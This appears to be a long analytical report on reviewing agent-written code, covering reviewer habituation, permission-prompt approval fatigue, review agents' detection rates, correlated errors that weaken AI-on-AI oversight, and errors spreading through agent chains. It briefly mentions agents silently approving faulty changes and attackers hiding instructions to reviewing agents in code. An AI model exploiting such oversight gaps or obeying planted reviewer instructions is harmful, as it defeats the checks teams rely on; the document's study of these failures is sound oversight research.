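Reviewers could be looking less closely as they get used to agents, even though the share of agent requests merged with no human review fell sharply between mid-2025 and February 2026. Most of that fall came after the period that Yu and colleagues studied. Even within the same period, more requests could get a review while each review became shallower, because the share of requests reviewed includes those that got only a brief look.

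Reviewers can also seem to be getting less careful when a team starts reviewing more of its requests. Suppose a team reviews only its 50 hardest agent requests each month and approves 30% of them at the first review. It then starts reviewing 25 routine requests as well, and approves 60% of those. The overall approval rate rises from 30% to 40%, since (15 + 15) ÷ 75 = 0.4. Comments per review would probably fall too, because routine changes need fewer. Yet nobody is reading any request less carefully, and the team now checks requests that it used to merge unread.

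### Polite reviews of repetitive code

Agents sometimes write a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. Each copy then needs its own fixes, and a developer who corrects one may not know about the other. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this fault, which reviewers might be overlooking.

The researchers used code embeddings to compare every new function in a pull request with every existing function in the project, and took the highest similarity as the request's redundancy score. Agent requests averaged 0.287 and human ones 0.153. Yet when a language model sorted reviewers' comments by emotion, those on agent requests were more often neutral or joyful and less often angry or disgusted. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less careful, so duplication builds up unnoticed.

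The two findings fit together only loosely, because the redundancy scores come from one project, crewAI, while the emotions come from popular Python projects generally. In the data that Qi and colleagues studied, crewAI's reviewers approved only 31 of 283 agent requests, so a lot of the repetitive code may never have entered the project. The score could also favour people over agents. A request that adds no functions has nothing to compare, and if it counts as zero, agents would score higher just for adding functions more often.

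Tone is a poor guide to how closely reviewers look. A command such as "fix the failing test" is neutral, and people have less reason to get angry with a program than with a colleague. The emotion model was trained on general English, so it may also misread technical comments. The study is a good reason to search for existing functions during review, but it doesn't show that reviewers missed the duplicates because they had become used to agents.

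### What reviewers say they do

Most reviewers say they are stricter with agents. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written requests. In the survey, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written requests less than human ones, and 61.1% said they needed more evidence before approving them. If they ran out of time while still unsure about part of a change, 43.9% would block an AI-written request, compared with 19.4% for a human one.

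People who had reviewed more AI-written requests reported a slightly smaller gap in trust (a correlation of −0.13, at the edge of statistical significance). This is what we would expect if exposure made people less cautious, but respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether anyone changed.

It also measures intentions, and people may overestimate how careful they are. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as written by AI or by a person made no clear difference, but making the code more complex led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. Even a suspicious reviewer may approve faulty code if it is too hard to follow.

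### How much less checking would be sensible?

Trust calibration means adjusting how closely one checks a source to how often it has been right, so a reviewer should check a better agent less. How much less depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a standard review catches 80% of defects, and a missed defect costs 100 times as much as the review. If the agent's defect rate falls from 10% to 2%, the average loss each review prevents falls from 8 times the review's cost to 1.6 times, which still exceeds the cost of the review.

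If the only choice is between a standard review and none, the reviewer should keep reviewing even when the defect rate falls from 10% to 2%. A review that costs 1 prevents an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 at the higher rate and 1.6 at the lower one, both more than the review costs. Skipping review only makes sense when the defect rate is below 1.25%.

But reviewers can also spend more or less time on each change. Suppose every further stretch of time as long as a standard review catches 80% of the defects that remain. If p is the defect rate and t is the time spent, measured in standard reviews, then:

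expected cost per change = t + 100 × p × 0.2ᵗ

The cost is lowest when another minute of reading costs as much as it saves, which gives t = ln(100 × p × ln 5) ÷ ln 5.

| | 10% defect rate | 2% defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best review time, in standard reviews | 1.73 | 0.73 |
| Share of defects that escape | 6% | 31% |
| Defects the reviewer finds per 1,000 changes | 94 | 14 |
| Defects that escape per 1,000 changes | 6 | 6 |

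So a sensible reviewer would cut their reading time by more than half. They would miss a much larger share of the defects, but no more defects in total. They would also approve more and find less to comment on, like the repeat reviewers in the study. A reviewer who stopped reading would show the same pattern, but would let through 20 defects per 1,000 changes instead of six.

Reviewers shouldn't cut their time equally on every change. If a mistake in the audit log costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the best review time at a 2% defect rate is 2.16 times the standard. That is longer than the best time for an ordinary change when the agent's defect rate was five times as high.

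The reviewer also has to know that the agent has improved, and a short run of good experiences is weak evidence. An agent with a 10% defect rate still has about a one in six chance of producing 17 sound changes in a row (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17). Ruling out a defect rate above 2% with 95% confidence takes about 150 sound changes in a row, and the reviewer must read each one well enough to know it was sound. Most people in the study had reviewed fewer agent requests than that. They could have relied on colleagues' experience or published tests, but their own experience could not have justified reviewing much less closely.

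### Telling calibration from habituation

Better evidence would come from watching how checking responds to risk and to bad news:

| What to observe | Calibrated trust | Habituation |
|---|---|---|
| Where reading time falls | Mainly on changes where a mistake would be cheap | On costly changes as well |
| After the agent causes a serious failure | Reading time rises and stays up until the record improves | Reading time soon returns to its old level |
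| When a new model replaces the old one | Reviewers check more until they know its defect rate | Reviewers carry on as before |
| Escaped defects as the agent improves | The number stays low | The number approaches the agent's total defects |

In public projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that people skipped review far more often for agents' test changes than for their bug fixes, which hints that reviewers adjust their scrutiny to how much each change needs it.

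Planting known faults measures the escape probability directly, but it doesn't separate the two explanations by itself. The sensible reviewer in the example misses 31% of faults instead of 6%, so they would miss more planted faults too. A company would also need to estimate the agent's real defect rate, for example by re-reviewing a random sample of approved changes very thoroughly.

### What people do with permission prompts

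The largest planted-fault test so far involved single commands instead of pull requests. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

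A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that reviewers are careless, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything. But people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so these rejections don't necessarily show that users are checking for safety.

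Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how practitioners make permission decisions, said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. Some skipped the check when they were short of time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%, so they may be replacing one form of oversight with another.

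Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is consistent with habituation, but it accounts for the smaller part of the problem. The escape probability rose from about 0.83 to 0.95, so most testers would have approved the dangerous command even near the start. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts without checking them from their own work, or they may never have read the prompts at all. People who click quickly may also get through more prompts, in which case the later figure partly reflects which testers were still responding.

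The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low number, since it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the true refusal rate could be well above 13.6% and still be low. The result applies less clearly to pull requests. A permission prompt interrupts people during another task, which is when Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency, whereas a pull request can wait until the reviewer has time to read it.

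## How well do agents review other agents' work?

The best review agents now find most of the known bugs in popular public projects, but they do much worse on faulty changes that have already passed the tests. Language models tend to overlook the same errors, which limits how much a second agent helps. Much of the published evidence measures only how much the agents comment, how fast they respond and which changes get merged, not whether they detect errors.

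### From diff to verdict

A review agent is a language model that reads a proposed change, looks up related code and reports the problems it finds. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first tried several existing review tools, which worked fairly well but weren't flexible enough. Its engineers then gave a model the diff and asked it to find bugs. The model returned vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that didn't exist and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

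Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system that replaced this. A program removes files that are usually noise, such as lock files and most generated code, and classifies the change by size. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one general reviewer. A change of more than 100 lines, or any change to security-related files, gets up to seven specialists in areas such as security, performance and documentation. Each specialist can search the codebase. Its prompt includes a list of what not to report, which the engineers found especially useful.

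A coordinating agent then merges duplicate findings, drops those that look speculative or wrong, and checks the source code when it is unsure. It approves a change that has a single warning, withdraws approval if several warnings suggest a risky pattern, and blocks the merge if it finds a critical problem. An engineer can override it by commenting "break glass".

Steps that reduce noise can also hide real problems. For example, these agents might never see a library update that changes only a lock file, though Cloudflare may well have other checks for such updates.

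Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar process. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, compared with a median time of under four minutes and an average cost of $1.19 at Cloudflare. The tool leaves approval to a person, although Anthropic's newer Claude Ship can approve routine changes.

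### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic reports that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced its agent review tool. Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The rise suggests that the agents comment on many changes that people used to approve without comment, but it doesn't show how many bugs the agents miss. The 1% figure probably understates the error rate, since engineers can ignore a finding they disagree with instead of marking it incorrect. The company's best example is a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a running service. The engineer who wrote it said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem.

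Cloudflare counted 131,246 reviews in 30 days, with about 1.2 findings each. Engineers used the override on 0.6% of merge requests (pull requests). This low rate doesn't necessarily mean they agreed with the reviews, because Cloudflare tuned the system to approve in doubtful cases, and nobody needs to override an approval.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI has its own model review every internal pull request. The reviewer is part of the same Codex model that writes the code, and over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. These reactions show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure the probability that an error escapes review, because developers can't react to a comment that the reviewer failed to make.

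### Which products review which

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data include 248,641 public agent requests with an AI review. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 requests that had both kinds of review. Copilot reviewing Copilot made up 80% of the same-product group.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb call this "closed-loop" review, meaning that an AI product wrote the request and an AI product reviewed it, though people may have reviewed it too. The "same product" may not be the same model, because one product can run several models, and different products can share a model. The figures don't show how often a model checks its own work.

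The median time to the first AI review was 4.7 minutes when a product reviewed its own work and 1.2 minutes when another product did. The difference probably reflects which products were involved, since Copilot, the slowest reviewer, had a median of 17.7 minutes. Usable times were also available for only 31.9% of the same-product pairs, compared with 79.2% of the others.

Products showed no obvious leniency toward their own work. Three of the four reviewers with enough data wrote 58% to 65% more comments per request on their own product's work than on other work. But most of that difference came from a few requests with many comments, and the two groups of requests may have differed in size and difficulty.

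### Requests that only an AI reviewed

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 pull requests from the AIDev dataset that had at least one review comment. Their main comparison covers pull requests that received comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Projects merged 45.20% of the 281 reviewed only by AI tools and 68.37% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. Excluding pull requests that were still open narrows the gap from 23 percentage points to about 20.

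Selection could explain a lot of this. People tend to comment on changes they might want, so a request without human comments may be one that no maintainer cared about. The AI-only group also leaves out requests on which the AI had no comments, and those were probably some of the best.

The merge rates could differ even if the choice of reviewer had no effect. Suppose active projects merge 75% of requests and neglected ones merge 35%, whoever reviews them. If neglected projects supplied 75% of the AI-only requests and 17% of the human-only ones, the merge rates would be 45% for AI-only requests and 68% for human-only ones. Even if the reviewer did cause the gap, a low merge rate might be a good sign, because a strict reviewer stops more bad changes.

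The researchers suspected that noisy comments had led people to abandon requests. They took the 98 AI-only requests that closed without a merge and calculated a signal ratio for each:

signal ratio = comments about important problems ÷ all comments

The study searched review comments for keywords about important problems, such as crashes, security flaws and poor performance, and counted comments without them as noise. In 60.2% of the unmerged pull requests, 30% or less of the comments contained any of these keywords. But the study didn't calculate this share for merged requests, which may have had just as much noise, so the result can't show that noise led to rejection. The keywords are also a crude test, since a comment such as "this removes the audit log" might count as noise. And the tool with the most requests in the sample was GitHub's security scanner, which isn't a general code reviewer.

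*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) reports GPT-5.1's scores for 7,416 bot comments on 4,532 pull requests filed by agents. On a scale from 1 to 10, the comments averaged 6.91 for relevance, 6.96 for clarity and 8.69 for conciseness. Pull requests with more bot comments tended to have less relevant ones (a correlation of −0.20) and to take longer to merge (0.19). Both correlations are weak, and large or difficult changes would attract more comments and take longer anyway. A comment can also address the right line and still be wrong, so the relevance scores don't measure how often the bots were correct.

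*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that, in 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, developers adopted human reviewers' suggestions more often than agents'. The human suggestions may have been more useful, or developers may just find it easier to ignore a program than a colleague.

### How many bugs do review agents find?

Researchers can measure detection directly by giving agents changes with known bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a test from 1,000 pull requests in 98 public projects. Half contained a bug that a human reviewer had caught before the merge, and the rest contained one that people found only afterward. The agents didn't know there was a bug and ranked their findings by severity.

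The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five findings 71.9% of the time. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had found later. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 47.7% overall about five months earlier, so review agents have improved quickly.

The agents still had trouble with bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the project. Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 further tasks from private company code, where such bugs were more common. Some agents also trusted misleading descriptions of the change, and they mostly read code rather than running it. Even Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns.

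*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) gives a much lower estimate. The strongest agent it tested found only about a third of the known defects. The gap between the two results shows how much detection rates depend on which bugs and agents are tested.

An agent that must decide whether to accept a change has a harder job than one that only lists possible problems. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites, to review. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stronger tests, followed by a check of every result, showed that 55 were wrong. The models could run the code and write their own tests, and the researchers varied how much effort the models put in.

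| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were fairly rare. Across all settings, including medium effort, the models rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%.

The 45% probably overstates how often the best reviewer made a mistake. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the issue may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked, so accepting the change could have been reasonable. But the audit log in the running example also disappeared because an issue was incomplete.

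These changes were difficult because the tests had already removed the easy cases. A review agent that runs after CI also receives the harder cases, so its escape probability in practice may be closer to these figures than to the 28% that the best agent missed in Yang and colleagues' test.

### When the reviewer rewrites the code

Agents that edit the code they review can make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. One of the models then reviewed each solution and produced a final version without running it. The table shows the share of final versions that passed hidden tests.

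| Author | No review | Claude reviewed | GPT-5.5 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three that had failed but broke 13 that had worked. In one of the 13, it replaced a correct method for finding a median with one that failed. But it improved its own solutions, so a different model isn't always a better reviewer than the model that wrote the work. The reviewer's ability relative to the author's seems to matter more than whether they are different models.

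Newer models have since replaced these, and the instructions required a complete program even if the original was fine, which made a rewrite more likely. A reviewer that could only comment would have done less damage. The result is more relevant to repair agents, whose edits need their own tests.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. When their misses are correlated, meaning that they tend to overlook the same errors, the second review catches fewer of the errors the first one missed, and more than 4% get through.

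To see how much less, score each reviewer 1 for an error it misses and 0 for one it catches. If both have miss rate m, each score has an average of m and a variance of m(1 − m). With a correlation of ρ between the scores, their covariance is ρm(1 − m). The chance that both miss an error is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.2, the results are:

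- ρ = 0: 0.04 + 0 = 0.04, or 4%
- ρ = 0.5: 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%

So a correlation of 0.5 triples the number of errors that get through. When the first reviewer misses an error, the second also misses it 60% of the time (0.12 ÷ 0.2), even though it misses only 20% of errors overall. If the correlation were 1, the second reviewer would catch none of the errors the first one missed.

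Agents that run on different models can still miss the same errors. Some errors are hard for any reviewer to notice, and two agents that read the same misleading issue may both accept the same wrong change.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including 65 that both missed. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss about 54. The correlation between their misses is about 0.3, after accounting for their different miss rates.

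This suggests a second model is useful but far from independent. However, GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The automatic scoring may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it compared them with Korean text and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Larger studies of other tasks also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

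A model can grade another model too generously when they share errors, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. This looks like self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly, but it can happen even when the judge doesn't favor a familiar style.

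Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether choosing a different model as judge solves the problem. They measured how much more often models gave the same answers than their accuracy would predict. They had nine judges mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model.

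The researchers also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. This is worrying because a more capable reviewer may miss fewer errors overall, but the errors it still misses may more often be ones that the agent that did the work would miss too. The models date from 2025 or earlier, though, and the trend may not have continued.

More recent papers found similar results. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across models from three companies, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

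None of these numbers should be used in the formula for two reviewers. The 60% and 87% figures measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while the formula requires how often both are wrong on the same item. Forecasting is also quite different from finding bugs. The results make independence a poor assumption, but the correlation for code review remains uncertain.

Review also doesn't need a majority, because in code review, one agent that notices a bug may be enough. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. But if any agent can block a change, the team has to deal with every agent's false alarms.

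### Should agents replace routine human review?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should review other agents' work. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code that somebody must take legal responsibility for. Agents would handle most features, bug fixes, library updates and refactoring.

Monperrus argues that agents can do everything teams want from review, including finding defects, enforcing style and explaining changes to colleagues, and can do it faster and more cheaply than people. Monperrus also thinks that having agents write code while people review it is a dead end, because people can't keep up with the volume and end up approving changes without properly checking them, which gives false assurance. As agents improve, human review catches fewer additional bugs but still costs as much.

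The point about false assurance is a good argument against rubber-stamping, but some companies have responded to AI by spending more time on review. Monperrus also presents no new experiment, and much of the evidence is about how well agents write code, which is a different skill from reviewing it.

The strongest reply is that people who do read changes catch bugs that agents miss. The detection rates from Yang and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Their best agent missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those found after the merge. If people catch a share h of all bugs before merging, then:

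Missed by the agent alone = 0.204h + 0.358(1 − h)

Missed by both = 0.358(1 − h)

| Bugs that people catch | Missed by people alone | Missed by the agent alone | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 31% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 28% | 18% |
| 80% | 20% | 23% | 7% |

On these figures, the agent alone does better than people alone unless people catch more than about 76% of bugs. This supports Monperrus if a team can use only one kind of review. But using both is always better, and people add the most when they review carefully.

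The estimate assumes that people read just as closely when they have an agent's review, which may be too optimistic. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to additional minor problems but didn't help them find additional serious ones or save them time. Human reviewers may therefore contribute more if they read the change before they see the agent's findings.

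Monperrus acknowledges that agents can silently approve a faulty change and that an author and reviewer from the same model family may share blind spots. Monperrus proposes remedies that include requiring several independent reviewers to agree and using specialised models for security. These should help, but less so if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults. An attacker could also hide instructions to reviewing agents in the code, which Monperrus recognises as an unsolved problem.

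Under this proposal, a person steps in when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold. If every agent misses an error, none will report uncertainty about it, so a person would step in only if the change crossed the threshold.

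## How does an error change as it passes from agent to agent?

When a review misses an error, the next agent may repair it, copy it or rework it into something that looks sound, so a chain can be more or less reliable than one would expect from its individual steps. In experiments, agents often adopted another agent's wrong answer even when they had the evidence to reject it. Repeating the same kind of check at every handoff caught few of the errors that the first check had missed.

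### The simplest model of a chain

Suppose each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and the result is right only if every step succeeds. Then:

P(the result is right) = pⁿ

A chain of twenty steps that each succeed 99% of the time gives the right result about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, this falls to about 36%. For the chain to be right 90% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.5% of the time.

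The model holds only if steps fail independently and nothing repairs a failure. Real chains often meet neither condition. Suppose each step turns a right result wrong 5% of the time but also corrects a wrong one 20% of the time. The share of wrong results then levels off at 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%, so after twenty steps the chain is right about 80% of the time, compared with 36% without repairs.

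Several steps can also fail for the same reason. If 5% of requests are so misleading that every step fails on them, and no step fails on the rest, then each step succeeds 95% of the time and so does the whole chain. Something similar happened in the audit-log example, where the coding agent and the review agent both relied on the same badly worded issue.

Reworking a result can make an error in it harder to see, and so less likely to be fixed. If each step in the first example fixed only 2% of wrong results, the result would be right about 45% of the time after twenty steps.

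### A relay of twenty edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) comes close to testing the pⁿ model. The study gave 19 language models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, sheet music and Python code. In each round, a model made an edit and then reversed it in a separate session. For example, it split a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merged the files. A perfect model would return the original document. After ten rounds, or twenty sessions, the study measured how much of the original was left.

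The table treats the score after one round as p and compares p¹⁰ with the measured result.

| Model | Score after one round | Predicted after ten rounds | Measured after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

All five models did better than predicted, probably because the damage overlapped. A model can't lose the same passage twice, and passages that survived the early rounds may have been easier to preserve. Most documents also had fewer than ten edits, so the relay repeated some of them. Even so, the top three models, among the best available in April 2026, lost an average of about 25% of the content.

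GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round but 16 points apart after ten. A team therefore can't reliably use an agent's success rate on single tasks to predict how it will do in a long chain.

Python was the only field in which most models did well, with 17 of the 19 preserving the code almost perfectly. This is good news for software, but only for errors in which a model damages what it was given, which is what the relay measures. The error in the audit-log example was of a different kind, because the coding agent did exactly what the issue asked.

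### Why the next agent doesn't fix the mistake

Passing along a bad draft can do harm, because the next agent may not ignore it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a single handoff. The receiving model got a task and the evidence it needed, with or without another model's answer. Four of the five task sets involved answering questions about texts, and the fifth involved writing database queries.

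Five receiving models got a total of 2,667 cases right without the other model's message. With the message added, they got 297 of those cases (11.1%) wrong, and the share reached 32% for the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 reversals that were audited, the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer.

The messages also helped in many cases that the receiver would otherwise have got wrong. But when the receiver had its own evidence, the gains and losses almost cancelled out, leaving an average effect of −0.6 percentage points.

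Writing database queries is the closest of these tasks to software work. GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, wrote the wrong query in 92 cases. A second copy would have got 17 of those right on its own, but got only 6 right after seeing the wrong query.

In a sample of their written reasoning, the receivers cited the right evidence and then gave the sender's answer anyway. Neither labelling the message as unverified tool output nor telling the receiver to put the evidence first made a clear difference. Letting the receiver answer before it saw the message didn't protect its correct answers.

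In the audit-log example, then, the review agent might still be swayed by the coding agent's explanation of why the module had to be removed, even if it saw the operator's original sentence and so had the evidence it needed.

A message with a wrong conclusion can still contain useful work. On one set of questions, wrong answers from Kimi K2.6 raised the receiver's score by 19.1 points on the 69 questions the receiver couldn't solve alone, and lowered it by 22.8 points on the 18 it could. Kimi's reasoning often included the right answer somewhere. A receiver that discarded every doubtful message would lose this benefit.

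### Following a false figure through four agents

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed planted errors through a longer chain of agents that wrote financial reports. A Researcher copied figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent after the Researcher saw only the previous agent's text, not the filings.

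Singh and Pawar ran the chain on 140 questions. On each question, as soon as the Researcher finished, a program changed two or three of its numbers, introducing 346 errors in all. The program moved amounts up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

They illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the Researcher's text gives $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% from the previous year. The Writer then reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply-chain disruption, and the Reviewer approves the report as sound. (The change to Boeing's figure is about 13%, below the experiment's minimum, so this seems to be an illustration rather than one of the 346 cases.)

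In the example, a rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a figure of about $65.7 billion the year before. With the true number, the Analyst would have found a fall of about 4%, and the Writer would have had no rise to explain. The false figure therefore led to a false trend and a false cause, and correcting only the original number in the final report would leave both in place.

### Do errors become harder to see?

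To measure how visible the errors were, Singh and Pawar had GPT-4o audit each agent's output without access to the filings, and had a simple program compare the numbers in it with known correct values. In a separate run with no checks, they tracked how many false figures remained in the text.

| Output of | GPT-4o detected | Number matcher detected | False figures still in the text, separate run |
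|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 92.2% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 60.7% |

By the end, both detectors missed 23.7% of the errors. Singh and Pawar conclude that each stage hides errors more deeply, until almost nobody could recover them. But the last column suggests that detection fell partly because the Writer simply left out some of the false figures. The detection rates are shares of all 346 errors, so an omitted figure counts as missed. In the separate run, more than a quarter of the false figures disappeared at the Writer stage.

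The drop in detection at the Analyst stage is better evidence that errors became harder to see, because both detectors did much worse there even though nearly all the false figures were still present. But the comparison is rough, because the detection test used GPT-4o-mini agents and the other run used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Better judges detected more errors but still missed some. On the Researcher's output, where errors were easiest to see, Qwen3.5-397B did best of the other models tested, detecting 87.0% of them. Changed percentages were easier to spot than changed amounts. Without the filing, a judge can only assess whether a number is plausible, and $71.2 billion is a plausible cost for Boeing.

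### Gates at every handoff

The Gemini run compared three arrangements:

| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Each gate checked numbers, marked false ones and passed a correction to the next agent. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the end check ran after the last agent, when the errors it found could no longer be corrected. The small difference between having that check and having none is therefore presumably due to chance. A late check would be more useful to a team that sent faulty reports back for correction or refused to publish them.

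The gates also had access to the correct answers, and they raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions. A software team rarely has a list of correct values for a change it has just requested, so the 16.2% is close to a best case.

The lower quality score is less worrying than it looks. In 87 of the 266 interventions, the next agent removed the false figure without adding the correct one, leaving a gap. The quality judge scored consistency without access to the correct figures, so a smooth report based on a false number could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

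### Does the product formula work?

Singh and Pawar multiplied the three gates' escape probabilities to predict how many errors would survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The predicted value is 10.6%, but the measured value is 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap to the matcher's failure to recognise figures that agents had rounded or reformatted.

A more basic problem with the formula is that Singh and Pawar calculated the rates for gates 2 and 3 from all 346 errors, when they should have used only the errors that had escaped the earlier gates. Gate 1 caught 75.4% of the errors and all three gates together caught 76.9%, so gates 2 and 3 added 1.5 points. Their correct combined rate is therefore about 6% of the 24.6% that got past gate 1. If the gates had missed errors independently, together they would have caught about 89%.

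The formula also assumes that every error that escapes the gates survives. With no gates, it would predict that all errors survive, but the agents dropped many of the false figures by themselves. If the 23.1% of errors that escaped all three gates survived at the unchecked rate of 60.7%, they would make up about 14 of the 16.2 percentage points. The original prediction therefore comes fairly close only because its two mistakes partly cancel.

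The later gates look weak partly for the same reason, since the text they checked contained fewer errors:

| | Caught, as a share of all 346 errors | Errors still in the text | Caught, as a share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Gate 2 | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Gate 3 | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

The rough estimates in the last column suggest that gate 2 was nearly as good as gate 1 at catching the errors that reached it. Most of the errors gate 2 caught were ones that gate 1 had already marked.

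Many corrections didn't take effect straight away. Of the 346 errors, gate 1 marked about 261, and about 243 were still in the Analyst's text, so at least 158 were both marked and still present. Gate 2 may therefore have been useful as a reminder, even though it found few new errors. Singh and Pawar recommend prioritizing the first gate over the others, but they didn't test this advice by running the chain with gate 1 alone.

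### Repeating a check or adding a different one

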